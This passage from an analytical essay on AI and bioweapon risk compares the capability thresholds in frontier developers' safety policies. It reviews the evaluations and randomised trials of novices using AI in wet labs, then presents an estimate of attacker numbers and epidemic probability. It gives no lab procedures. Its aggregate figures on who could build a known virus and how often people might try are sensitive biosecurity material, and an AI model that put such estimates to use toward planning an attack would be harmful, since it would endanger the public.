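| Anthropic, known weapons | People or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and using it |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team, for example one with recent PhDs from leading programmes | Developing and using a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
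| OpenAI, "High" | A "novice," meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody, if the model can operate equipment by itself | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process for a new or regulated one without human involvement |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | "Threat actors" who use a released or stolen model | Developing, preparing or carrying out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat |

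Each of these thresholds concerns what somebody could do with a model's help, or what the model could do alone. None is based on the number of would-be attackers or on a model's knowledge.

The novices in the table are also more capable than the word suggests. A person with a science degree may have some laboratory experience, so the thresholds partly cover the group between beginners and specialists that AI seems to help most.

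Anthropic's wording has moved away from likelihood. Its 2023 policy covered models that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm," and anyone estimating that risk would have had to consider how many people might try. By May 2025 the threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, which is easier to test. Anthropic had added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programmes that March. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for new weapons, which now covers teams that lack a scarce specialist. In a note, it says it means teams "that would be realistic for real-world threat actors," so it does judge who might attack, though not how many.

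Anthropic also changed its promises. Until February 2026, it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For known weapons, it has promised to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. These protections no longer depend on any further finding about a model.

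OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four levels of risk. In April 2025 the company stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), and kept the High and Critical levels. It also separated two dangers that it had previously described in one sentence. Helping an expert develop a new threat now falls under Critical, which requires OpenAI to halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. Helping someone with basic training falls under High, which requires safeguards before release.

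OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the help available from the tools of 2021, before chatbots were in common use. If it compared each model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without crossing the threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, but the reasons concerned cybersecurity. The 2025 biology thresholds appear to have remained in force in early December.

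Google DeepMind's original 2024 threshold was significantly enabling "a non-expert to develop known biothreats." The September 2025 version referred instead to people with low to medium resources and to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so applying that threshold requires an assumption about how often people will try to cause such harm. In April 2026 the company added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls this an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

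Likelihood is a factor in all three policies, but mostly after a model has reached a threshold. To decide whether its protections are sufficient, Google DeepMind then considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. It also considers whether other public models have similar abilities and few safeguards. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI lists the danger beside its High threshold as a significant increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of biological or chemical terrorism. OpenAI also says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets its legal obligations, that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm.

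So the policies do take some account of attackers. A developer can decide to add safeguards without considering how many attackers there are, but it needs some view of them to say what the safeguards are for and when they are good enough.

### From helping a novice to answering questions

Critics who say that triggers rest on what a model knows have a better case against the tests. To find out whether a model could really help a novice, a developer would have to watch novices use it. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer starts from that ideal experiment and works down to tests that a company can run in an afternoon:

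1. **The ideal experiment.** Determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise try to produce and release a real weapon. Some have the model as well as search engines and textbooks, and a control group has everything except the model. Nobody could run this experiment, since it would involve making and releasing weapons.
2. **A harmless substitute.** People attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the work but involve nothing dangerous. This is possible, but slow and expensive.
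3. **A human expert in place of the model.** Some participants can message a specialist while they work and others cannot. The experiment shows where expert advice helps most, and developers can turn the conversations into quick tests, for example by asking a model to diagnose a problem from a participant's photograph.
4. **Questions and answers.** The developer asks the model about biology or chemistry, or checks whether it helps a person answer such questions.

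Karnofsky noted that the third experiment might show whether the whole worry is justified, although it tests no particular model. If novices did no better with a human specialist on call, an AI that imitated the specialist would hardly help them either. That result would strongly support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument.

In 2024 most developers relied on question-and-answer tests. Karnofsky defended this by arguing that a model that could guide a novice through a whole project should certainly be able to answer basic questions about it. If it cannot, it is probably far from the tripwire, and the developer does not need an expensive trial. The argument does not work in reverse, because a model that answers every question may still be useless to someone working in a laboratory.

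Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model could give a novice serious help. A model with that ability would always pass the written test, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the developer can dismiss the worry. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 16% (0.1 divided by 0.64). The test was therefore adequate while models were failing it, but a pass is weak evidence of danger.

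Once a model passes the existing tests, the developer must either run harder ones or act without knowing whether the model increases the danger in the real world. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed preparing "limit evals," the hardest tests that anyone could feasibly run. In one such test, a model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. Karnofsky wrote that even a model that passed might not increase the real-world danger, but the developer would have no practical way to find out and should therefore assume a strong possibility that it does.

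The tests can also understate or overstate a model's ability. A model may do badly because the testers did not know how to get its best work, and then do better for a more skilled user. It may also do well because its training data included similar questions. Karnofsky therefore suggested leaving a margin, so that safeguards begin when a model appears to be getting close.

OpenAI makes the same point about its own tests in its governance framework. Some can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. By then the company was using more than simple knowledge questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a specialised biology model, includes two sets of troubleshooting problems and several tests of biological prediction. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes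 a further test of GPT-6.2, released in November, in which an outside group measured how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model could complete by itself. These tests are closer to laboratory work than a quiz is, but none of them involves a novice doing hands-on work. A few trials have put novices in real laboratories, and these provide much better evidence about the thresholds.

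### The first activations

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections called ASL-3, which it had not used before. They included filters for dangerous questions about weapons and tighter security for the model's files. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any of its earlier models crossed the threshold for these protections. It said Claude Opus 4's knowledge and abilities had improved so much that it could no longer do so, though it had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold.

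Since October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds. Under the version then in force, Anthropic could release a model with the ordinary protections only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away." This kind of doubt was therefore a reason for safeguards, and the developer had to show that they were unnecessary.

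Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed one of those protections by deciding that its security standard need not defend against sophisticated employees who might steal a model. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. So the company did roughly count potential attackers when deciding which safeguards it could do without. The anthrax letters give reason for caution about that argument, because if the FBI was right, a single trained person with legitimate access carried out the attacks.

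OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser and other tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The company treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary.

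Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that the company had not reached its critical level, citing its own evaluations. She said it would not launch a model that had reached that level without appropriate protections. Companies word their thresholds differently, and a company that says a model has not reached a level may still be unable to rule out that it has, so Google's models were not necessarily less capable than other companies'.

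### Reasoning from possibility

In both activations, the companies acted on a risk they could not rule out. A critic could compare this to the 1990s, when officials prepared for an attack because they could not rule one out. OpenAI's condition that a danger be "plausible" requires only that someone can identify a way AI could cause the harm. An imaginative analyst can nearly always do that, as the scenario writers of the 1990s showed.

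Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire ability. If he is right, and doubt is enough to set off a trigger, then every sufficiently good model will set it off, and the commitment will in practice be unconditional. Someone who accepted it because dangerous models seemed far away would have agreed to permanent safeguards based on some written tests.

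Defenders can reply that the companies and the officials were uncertain about different things. No experiment could have told the officials whether somebody would attack, but further testing can sometimes show the companies whether a model has an ability they could not rule out. In cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and announced that it could not rule this out. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that after more tests the company believed the model did meet the threshold. The doubt had lasted less than four weeks, and the result justified the precaution by the company's own standard.

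Testers can let a model attack a practice computer system and see at once whether it succeeds, but a proper biology trial with novices takes weeks or months and can only approximate the real task. A company may also have little reason to pay for a trial after it has added the safeguards. "Cannot be ruled out" could then remain the final finding for years, and the reply would be much weaker.

More basically, a conditional safeguard makes a weaker claim than a prediction does. Cohen's claim that an attack was a matter of "when" would have been false if no attack had ever come. A promise to protect a model that could help a novice is consistent with any number of attacks, including none, so twenty quiet years are evidence against Cohen's forecast but not against the promise.

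But a promise that no outcome can contradict is also hard to correct. The company can say its safeguards worked if no attack follows, and that they were needed if one does. Supporters should therefore be willing to say what other evidence would make them relax a trigger. This could include trials in which novices gain nothing from a model, or proof that the safeguards obstruct useful research more than they reduce the danger.

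The 1999 CDC article also urged preparation as a precaution, without forecasting an attack, so the years since have not refuted it. But Sprinzak objected that the danger was too small to justify the spending, and that objection applies to precautions as much as to forecasts. Calling a measure a precaution answers the criticism that a prediction failed, but it does not show that the measure is justified.

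Whether safeguards are worth their cost depends partly on how often people would attempt an attack, as a rough calculation shows. Karnofsky wanted tripwires for dangers that could plausibly cause more than $100 billion in damage. Suppose that a model gives each attacker a 10% chance of causing that much, and that safeguards costing $100 million a year remove the chance entirely. The safeguards then prevent $10 billion in damage per attempt on average, so they pay for themselves if there is one attempt a century. A developer with good evidence about its model therefore hardly needs to know how many attackers there are.

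The result changes when the developer cannot rule the ability out. If there is a one in ten chance that the model has it, the safeguards break even at one attempt every ten years. If the chance is one in a hundred, they break even only at one attempt every year. Apart from Karnofsky's $100 billion and 10%, these figures are invented, and the cost could be much higher once it includes lost research. But whatever the figures, the weaker the evidence that the model has the ability, the more the case for safeguards depends on how many people would attack, which is the question the trigger was meant to avoid.

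### When the companies also predict

The defence is strongest when a company only makes a conditional promise, but companies also make forecasts. Some of these forecasts are about their own models, which Karnofsky encouraged because a developer that expects a dangerous ability in two years knows how long it has to prepare. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives said they expected upcoming models to reach the High level soon. A month later, the company treated ChatGPT agent as High. This only weakly confirms the forecast, because OpenAI made both the prediction and the classification, and classified the system without definitive evidence.

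Forecasts of ability do not repeat the error of the 1990s, because they do not predict whether anyone will attack. But the same warning went further than OpenAI's own threshold. In Fortune's summary, the coming models might enable even people with no scientific background to create dangerous agents, whereas OpenAI's High threshold covers people with a basic technical background. The news would therefore have left readers more alarmed than the policy would.

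Other statements are closer to predicting attacks. According to OpenAI's framework, an unprotected model at the High level would significantly increase the frequency of biological terrorism, which implies that some people would attack if they could. The claim is conditional on the model, but it still forecasts what people would do with it. Amodei makes a similar assumption openly when he worries about a potentially large number of malicious people. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* refers to "a growing array of biological threats" without any condition, although the phrase may include natural outbreaks.

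These statements also affect how much trust the companies' warnings deserve. By 2026 AI companies were offering protection against biological threats, though they had earlier seemed to have none to sell, unlike the businesses Sprinzak distrusted. In May OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, to help trusted developers build defences against biological attacks and pandemics, and Google was giving biosecurity groups wider access to its models and agents. A company with a defensive product can gain from a forecast of attacks, even if it also has good reasons for its safeguards.

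## What trials show about AI help in the laboratory

Since 2025, researchers have compared AI models with professional virologists, given novices biology problems to solve with and without AI, and had novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. The models did very well on written questions and helped novices a great deal with tasks done on a computer. They helped much less, if at all, with hands-on laboratory work, though the only large trial of such work could easily have missed a substantial effect.

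### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a METR researcher (METR, 2026). The result shocked Jasper Götting and his colleagues.

Each question usually has four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and help from colleagues. A virologist with a real problem would probably ask a colleague, so the experts' scores may understate how well they would do at work.

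The strict marking also makes the scores look low, including the experts' baseline of 21.6%. If every question had five statements and an expert judged each one correctly 74% of the time, the expert would get all five right on about 22% of questions (0.74 to the fifth power). Someone who judged 90% of statements correctly would score 59%.

That is close to what the best models now achieve. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the OpenAI model released in November 2026 scored about 61%, not counting questions it refused to answer. It did equally well on a revised version of the test designed to resist shortcuts, so test-taking tricks probably don't explain much of the score.

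But the test compares a model with experts, and no novice takes part, so it does not measure uplift.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, who worked mainly at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, measured novices' uplift on eight sets of biology tasks that people could complete on a screen. They recruited two groups:

- Ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each person alternated between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet.
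- Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer design and coding problems. Most did a single task, either with AI or without it.

People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answer against another's.

Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 2.63 to 6.87. Experts without AI had attempted four of the eight sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

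The figure of 4.16 may be a ratio of odds rather than of scores, though the improvement is large either way. Zhang and colleagues say the largest improvement on any one set was about fourfold, and an average would normally be smaller than that. A ratio of odds would explain why 4.16 is higher. If people went from 10% of answers right to 32%, their score would be 3.2 times as high, but their odds of being right would be about 4.2 times as high.

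The sample is a bigger worry because the comparison with experts, which concerns the written questions, depends on the ten people in the first group. All participants knew when they had AI, and most of those answering the written questions were staff on hourly pay with no bonus for correct answers. They had little reason to cheat, but perhaps also little reason to work through a hard virology problem without help. A few participants found questions from two of the public sets online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those sets. Even so, the bias would have to be very large to produce a gap of this size.

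In many cases the models scored higher alone than novices did with them. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good answers, although some had experience evaluating language models. A developer that tests its model without novice users may therefore overestimate how much it helps novices today. The result also suggests that novices would gain more if they learned to use the model well.

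### The Los Alamos pilot

Trials with real laboratory work are rarer because they are slow and hard to organise. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab spent three days on a harmless exercise with bacteria. One group had only the internet, and the other also had OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

The pilot was useful for learning how to run such a study, but ten people are too few to measure uplift. Suppose each group had five people, and all five with AI succeeded while only two without it did. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to AI about 8% of the time, given seven successes in total. Most researchers would not call that result significant, even though a rise in the success rate from 40% to 100% would be enormous.

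### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half were from biological subjects, so they were fairly similar to the novices described in some company policies, who have a basic technical background.

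An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told participants what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but nobody could help them and they could not study the subject at home.

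The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions, so those filters cannot explain the results. At the start the models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available in August. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

The five tasks resembled steps in building a virus, but the organisers kept them separate and used safe materials. Three were "core" tasks: growing cells, joining pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three as their main measure. They counted anyone who dropped out as having failed.

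| Task | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes with internet only (of 76) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring genetic material | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
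| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

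Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had completed them, that group would have been ahead.

The researchers had expected far more successes. When they chose the size of the trial, they assumed 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, expected 12% and 27%.

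The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 for the trial's own statistical test to find a significant difference. That means the AI group's observed success rate had to be more than two and a half times the internet group's.

The researchers also calculated how likely a trial like theirs was to detect a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, they would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been roughly 75%. The result is therefore compatible with AI making no difference, helping substantially, or even hindering participants somewhat.

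This makes the trial weak evidence that AI gives novices no help in the laboratory, but better evidence about how often they succeed. By a standard calculation, four successes out of 77 imply that the true success rate with AI was probably below 13%, less than half of what the forecasters expected. Most novices with mid-2025 models could not complete these tasks in eight weeks, even in a good laboratory with the materials provided.

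The result surprised many experts, and METR reports that several lowered their estimates of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* adds that respondents' estimates moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

### The signs that AI helped

The two groups differed most clearly in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The gap of almost 14 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average over the trial period, and its successful members typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet group.

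This task requires clean technique and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy, which beginners traditionally learn from someone experienced. The AI group's lead somewhat supports the claim that models can supply part of that skill. But more than half of the internet group succeeded without AI or a teacher, which the researchers had not expected. That result supports Brent and McKelvey's view that novices can learn more of this work from instructions than critics think, but it also means AI has less to add.

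The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get more from the limited data. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 people in 100 would succeed with the internet, about 28 would succeed with AI, though the number could plausibly be from 15 to 52. The researchers estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

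The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It also doesn't show that the advantage multiplies across a whole project. The same model estimates only a 1.32-fold gain for the three core tasks together, whereas three independent 1.42-fold gains would make success almost three times as likely. The 1.32-fold estimate is uncertain too.

The AI group also got further before failing. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the comparison group. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the count as 16 of 17. Both counts are less impressive than they sound because each step requires completing the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to be ahead at many later steps.

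Still, getting further may matter to someone who has more than eight weeks. Alternatively, AI may only help people reach the difficult part sooner. The trial's results cannot show which is true, because most participants had not finished when it ended.

### Bad advice, or clumsy hands?

At first, the DNA task seemed to show that the problem was a lack of physical skill. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which would mean that most of them had a sound plan but could not carry it out.

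Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was misleading. They and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI. Many participants had requested both the correct materials and several wrong ones, then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

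So more people failed because of a bad plan than because they could not carry out a good one. The AI models often gave wrong advice about choosing the pieces, which required no manual skill and is the kind of work that should suit them best.

This undermines the trial as proof that tacit skill is a barrier, but it also supports one of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's points. A trained biologist would have been more likely to notice the bad advice than the novices, many of whom followed it in the laboratory. And 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so correct advice was not enough for most of them.

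Better advice might have roughly doubled the number of successes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The internet group had 14. But the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or capable in the laboratory, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with such a plan.

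Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift. This is reasonable, but it is easier to correct a model's answers to old questions than to show that a new group of novices would succeed.

### Other reasons for the gap between screen and bench

Some participants may not have used AI well. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and each sent an average of 23 messages a day. A photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong, but 40% of participants apparently never uploaded an image. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models but not Anthropic's.

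Neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at growing cells. This is hard to interpret, since people who are struggling probably ask more questions, but it gives little reason to think that the AI group would have done much better by using the models more.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group grew less confident that AI was helping them, while those in the internet group grew more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A video can show how an experienced person moves and what a healthy sample looks like, which is hard to explain in text.

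Basic hand skills seem to have been less of an obstacle than one might expect. About four in five people in each group eventually passed the test of measuring small volumes. Those who passed typically needed eight attempts in the internet group and five in the AI group. The task suited practice because people could repeat it and get a number showing how accurate they were. The longer tasks gave them fewer chances to learn this way, since one attempt could take days and fail for many reasons.

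Time therefore limited what participants could do. The full trial offered 156 hours of laboratory work, and the organisers opened one task only after more than half the sessions had passed. In Karnofsky's example of a capability trigger, by comparison, a person has six months. Someone determined to cause harm might also work much longer hours than a paid volunteer.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. The participants did not have to obtain materials, build a laboratory, hide what they were doing or combine the tasks into one project. The organisers also simplified some of the work, especially the DNA task. The results therefore cannot show that the few people who completed the core tasks could have managed a whole project, even a harmless one.

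The participants were also probably more capable than most people. The 127 who took a test of non-verbal reasoning scored about 115 on average, compared with 100 for the general population. Scores on that test predicted success at growing cells, but earlier experience of biology did not. The "otherwise average" attacker Amodei worries about might do worse with the same models than these students did.

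All this makes it hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates how much AI would help a real attacker. METR thinks the trial may understate how useful a model is, because people need time to learn to use AI and others may build better tools around the model, but it acknowledges that nobody knows yet.

### The models of late 2026

By early December 2026, no published trial appeared to have tested novices in a wet lab with a model released that year. The best evidence from hands-on lab work therefore concerns models that were more than a year old. To judge what current models add, researchers have to rely on written tests, simulations and demonstrations with robots.

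These tests measure different abilities, so a model can improve on one and do worse on another. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the Virology Capabilities Test, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no distinct step forward in biology. Both models scored well above typical experts on all these tests, so another small improvement would be weak evidence of whether a beginner could use the advice.

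Turner reviewed OpenAI's measurements for the GPT-6.2 system card, the safety report it published with the model. In one new test, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to develop new computational methods. These tests could show whether a model is useful to researchers, but not whether it can help a novice do laboratory work.

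The simulated laboratory project in the same report comes closer, since GPT-6.2 Astra had to operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret data over what would be weeks of real work. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which a novice would probably lack. According to the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for how well a model must do before the uplift becomes concerning. Without one, even a precise score cannot show whether the model has reached the company's trigger.

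OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether an unrestricted version of the model could devise new biological threats. They asked it simple, open-ended questions, as someone without specialist knowledge might, and concluded that it was weak at this and struggled to combine known concepts creatively. That is mildly reassuring about new weapons, but it has little bearing on whether the model could help a novice with a known one.

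Other recent tests suggest that practical judgement remains difficult for AI. *BenchBench-Protocol* (August 2026) found that models were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence. They did worse when a task depended on tacit knowledge or on an expert's sense of the most likely explanation, which may be why they had more trouble with troubleshooting and adapting procedures. These results suggest weaker practical ability than the Virology Capabilities Test does, though the two tests use different questions and scoring.

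Test designers increasingly acknowledge the gap between their tests and real laboratory work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) covers the planning of DNA work but notes that it does not measure whether a model improves results at the bench. It also asks for a single answer, whereas a scientist would normally report back and ask again. In November OpenAI introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that tests based on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work, where experiments fail and observations conflict.

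Two robot demonstrations provide some evidence from real laboratories. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), an older OpenAI model guided a robot through a routine DNA procedure. A human assistant supplied photographs of the equipment and told the model where the materials were. In *LabApprentice* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, did the bench work and decided whether the results met their criteria. Neither demonstration compared novices who had AI help with novices who didn't.

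The companies have acted without waiting for such a comparison. In August OpenAI treated two versions of GPT-5.6 as High capability in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic had used trials with people when it decided to add stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues say that those trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, but that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. Planning is also a different task from laboratory work, as the difference between Zhang's results and Active Site's shows.

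More trials would be expensive but affordable for the industry. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. During the eight weeks of laboratory work alone, companies released four new frontier models. METR proposes running trials about every six months, independently of model releases, and using them to check what the quicker tests mean. Repeating the DNA task with a 2026 model would be especially informative, because it would show whether better advice leads to more successes or novices still fail even with a good plan.

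Trained biologists, the group that many biosecurity experts worry about most, would be harder to study because they are difficult to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard task. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from July 2026, says that the model gave experts meaningful uplift on tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes, but that they still had to make up for its poor judgement. The report relies on assessments by knowledgeable testers, and a randomised trial could find something different, as Active Site's did for novices.

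## How many people would try, and whether AI changes the number

Trials with volunteers can measure how often novices succeed in a laboratory with AI help, but not how many people would attempt a biological attack. The risk depends on both numbers, and the second is much harder to estimate.

Dario Amodei thinks people seldom have both the skill and the motive to attack, and he worries that AI could give the skill to those who have the motive. The danger could therefore grow even if the number of people who want to attack stays the same. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted by Transformer, he writes that if malicious people have an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it." He adds that AI might let people who already have the expertise cause more destruction.

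"Sooner or later" covers a wide range of risks. An annual risk of 1% gives an even chance of an attack within about 70 years, while at 0.01% that takes about 7,000 years. Cohen's "when" was just as vague, although Amodei makes his claim conditional on an easy method.

His argument also depends on why so few people have both the skill and the motive. Both may simply be rare, with trained biologists about as likely as anyone else to be malicious. Or long training may filter out malicious people or give them too much to lose. In that case, most people with the motive are untrained, and a technology that helps untrained people would reach more of them.

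### Righetti's calculation

Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, has made the most detailed public attempt to quantify the argument, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). The paper estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker would cause an epidemic, with and without AI help. A lone attacker here is one person, or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak of a disease that spreads between people and kills more than 10,000 within three years.

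These definitions exclude state programmes, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and attacks like the anthrax letters. Righetti therefore suggests treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

He divides people who could afford the equipment into three groups by education. For each group he estimates how many could make a known virus in a good laboratory, how many of those could also manage the practical side, such as avoiding the police, and how many would try in a given year. Trying means putting in at least a month of effort. He then estimates the chance that a released virus would start an epidemic.

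In the AI scenario, a model with no added safeguards raises the share of people with science degrees who can make a virus within three months by ten percentage points. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of security experts judges satisfactory. No published trial has shown an effect this large. Active Site found no significant improvement with mid-2025 models, although its margin of error was wide enough to include a rise of about ten points on the easier tasks.

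| | Biologists with a laboratory PhD | People with a science, technology, engineering or mathematics degree | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Could make a known virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Of those, could also manage the practical side | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, without AI | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
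| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |

About 20 million people have science degrees, and they roughly match the "novices" in some company policies. Without AI, 1% of them, or 200,000 people, could make a virus, and about 52,000 of those could also manage the practical side. If 0.03 per million try in a year, the chance that one of those 52,000 tries is about 0.16% a year. One release in five starts an epidemic, so this group adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly risk.

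Adding the three groups gives 0.15% a year, or about one epidemic every 650 years. With AI, the total is about 1.1%. Righetti also ran simulations in which every estimate can vary, and his central results are almost the same, 0.15% and 1.05%. His 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to 12.75% with it. The top of the range without AI is higher than his central estimate with AI.

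He puts the expected deaths at about 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 with it, though in many years nobody would die. Both figures are medians from the simulations. The averages would be higher because a few simulated epidemics are enormous.

### Where the rate of attempts comes from

Righetti acknowledges that the estimate of how many people would try is the weakest part of his calculation. For people with science degrees, he estimates that 0.03 per million, or about one in 33 million, would make a serious attempt in a given year. The yearly murder rate in the United States is roughly 2,000 times higher, at 50 to 80 per million.

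He reached this figure by comparing several rough estimates:

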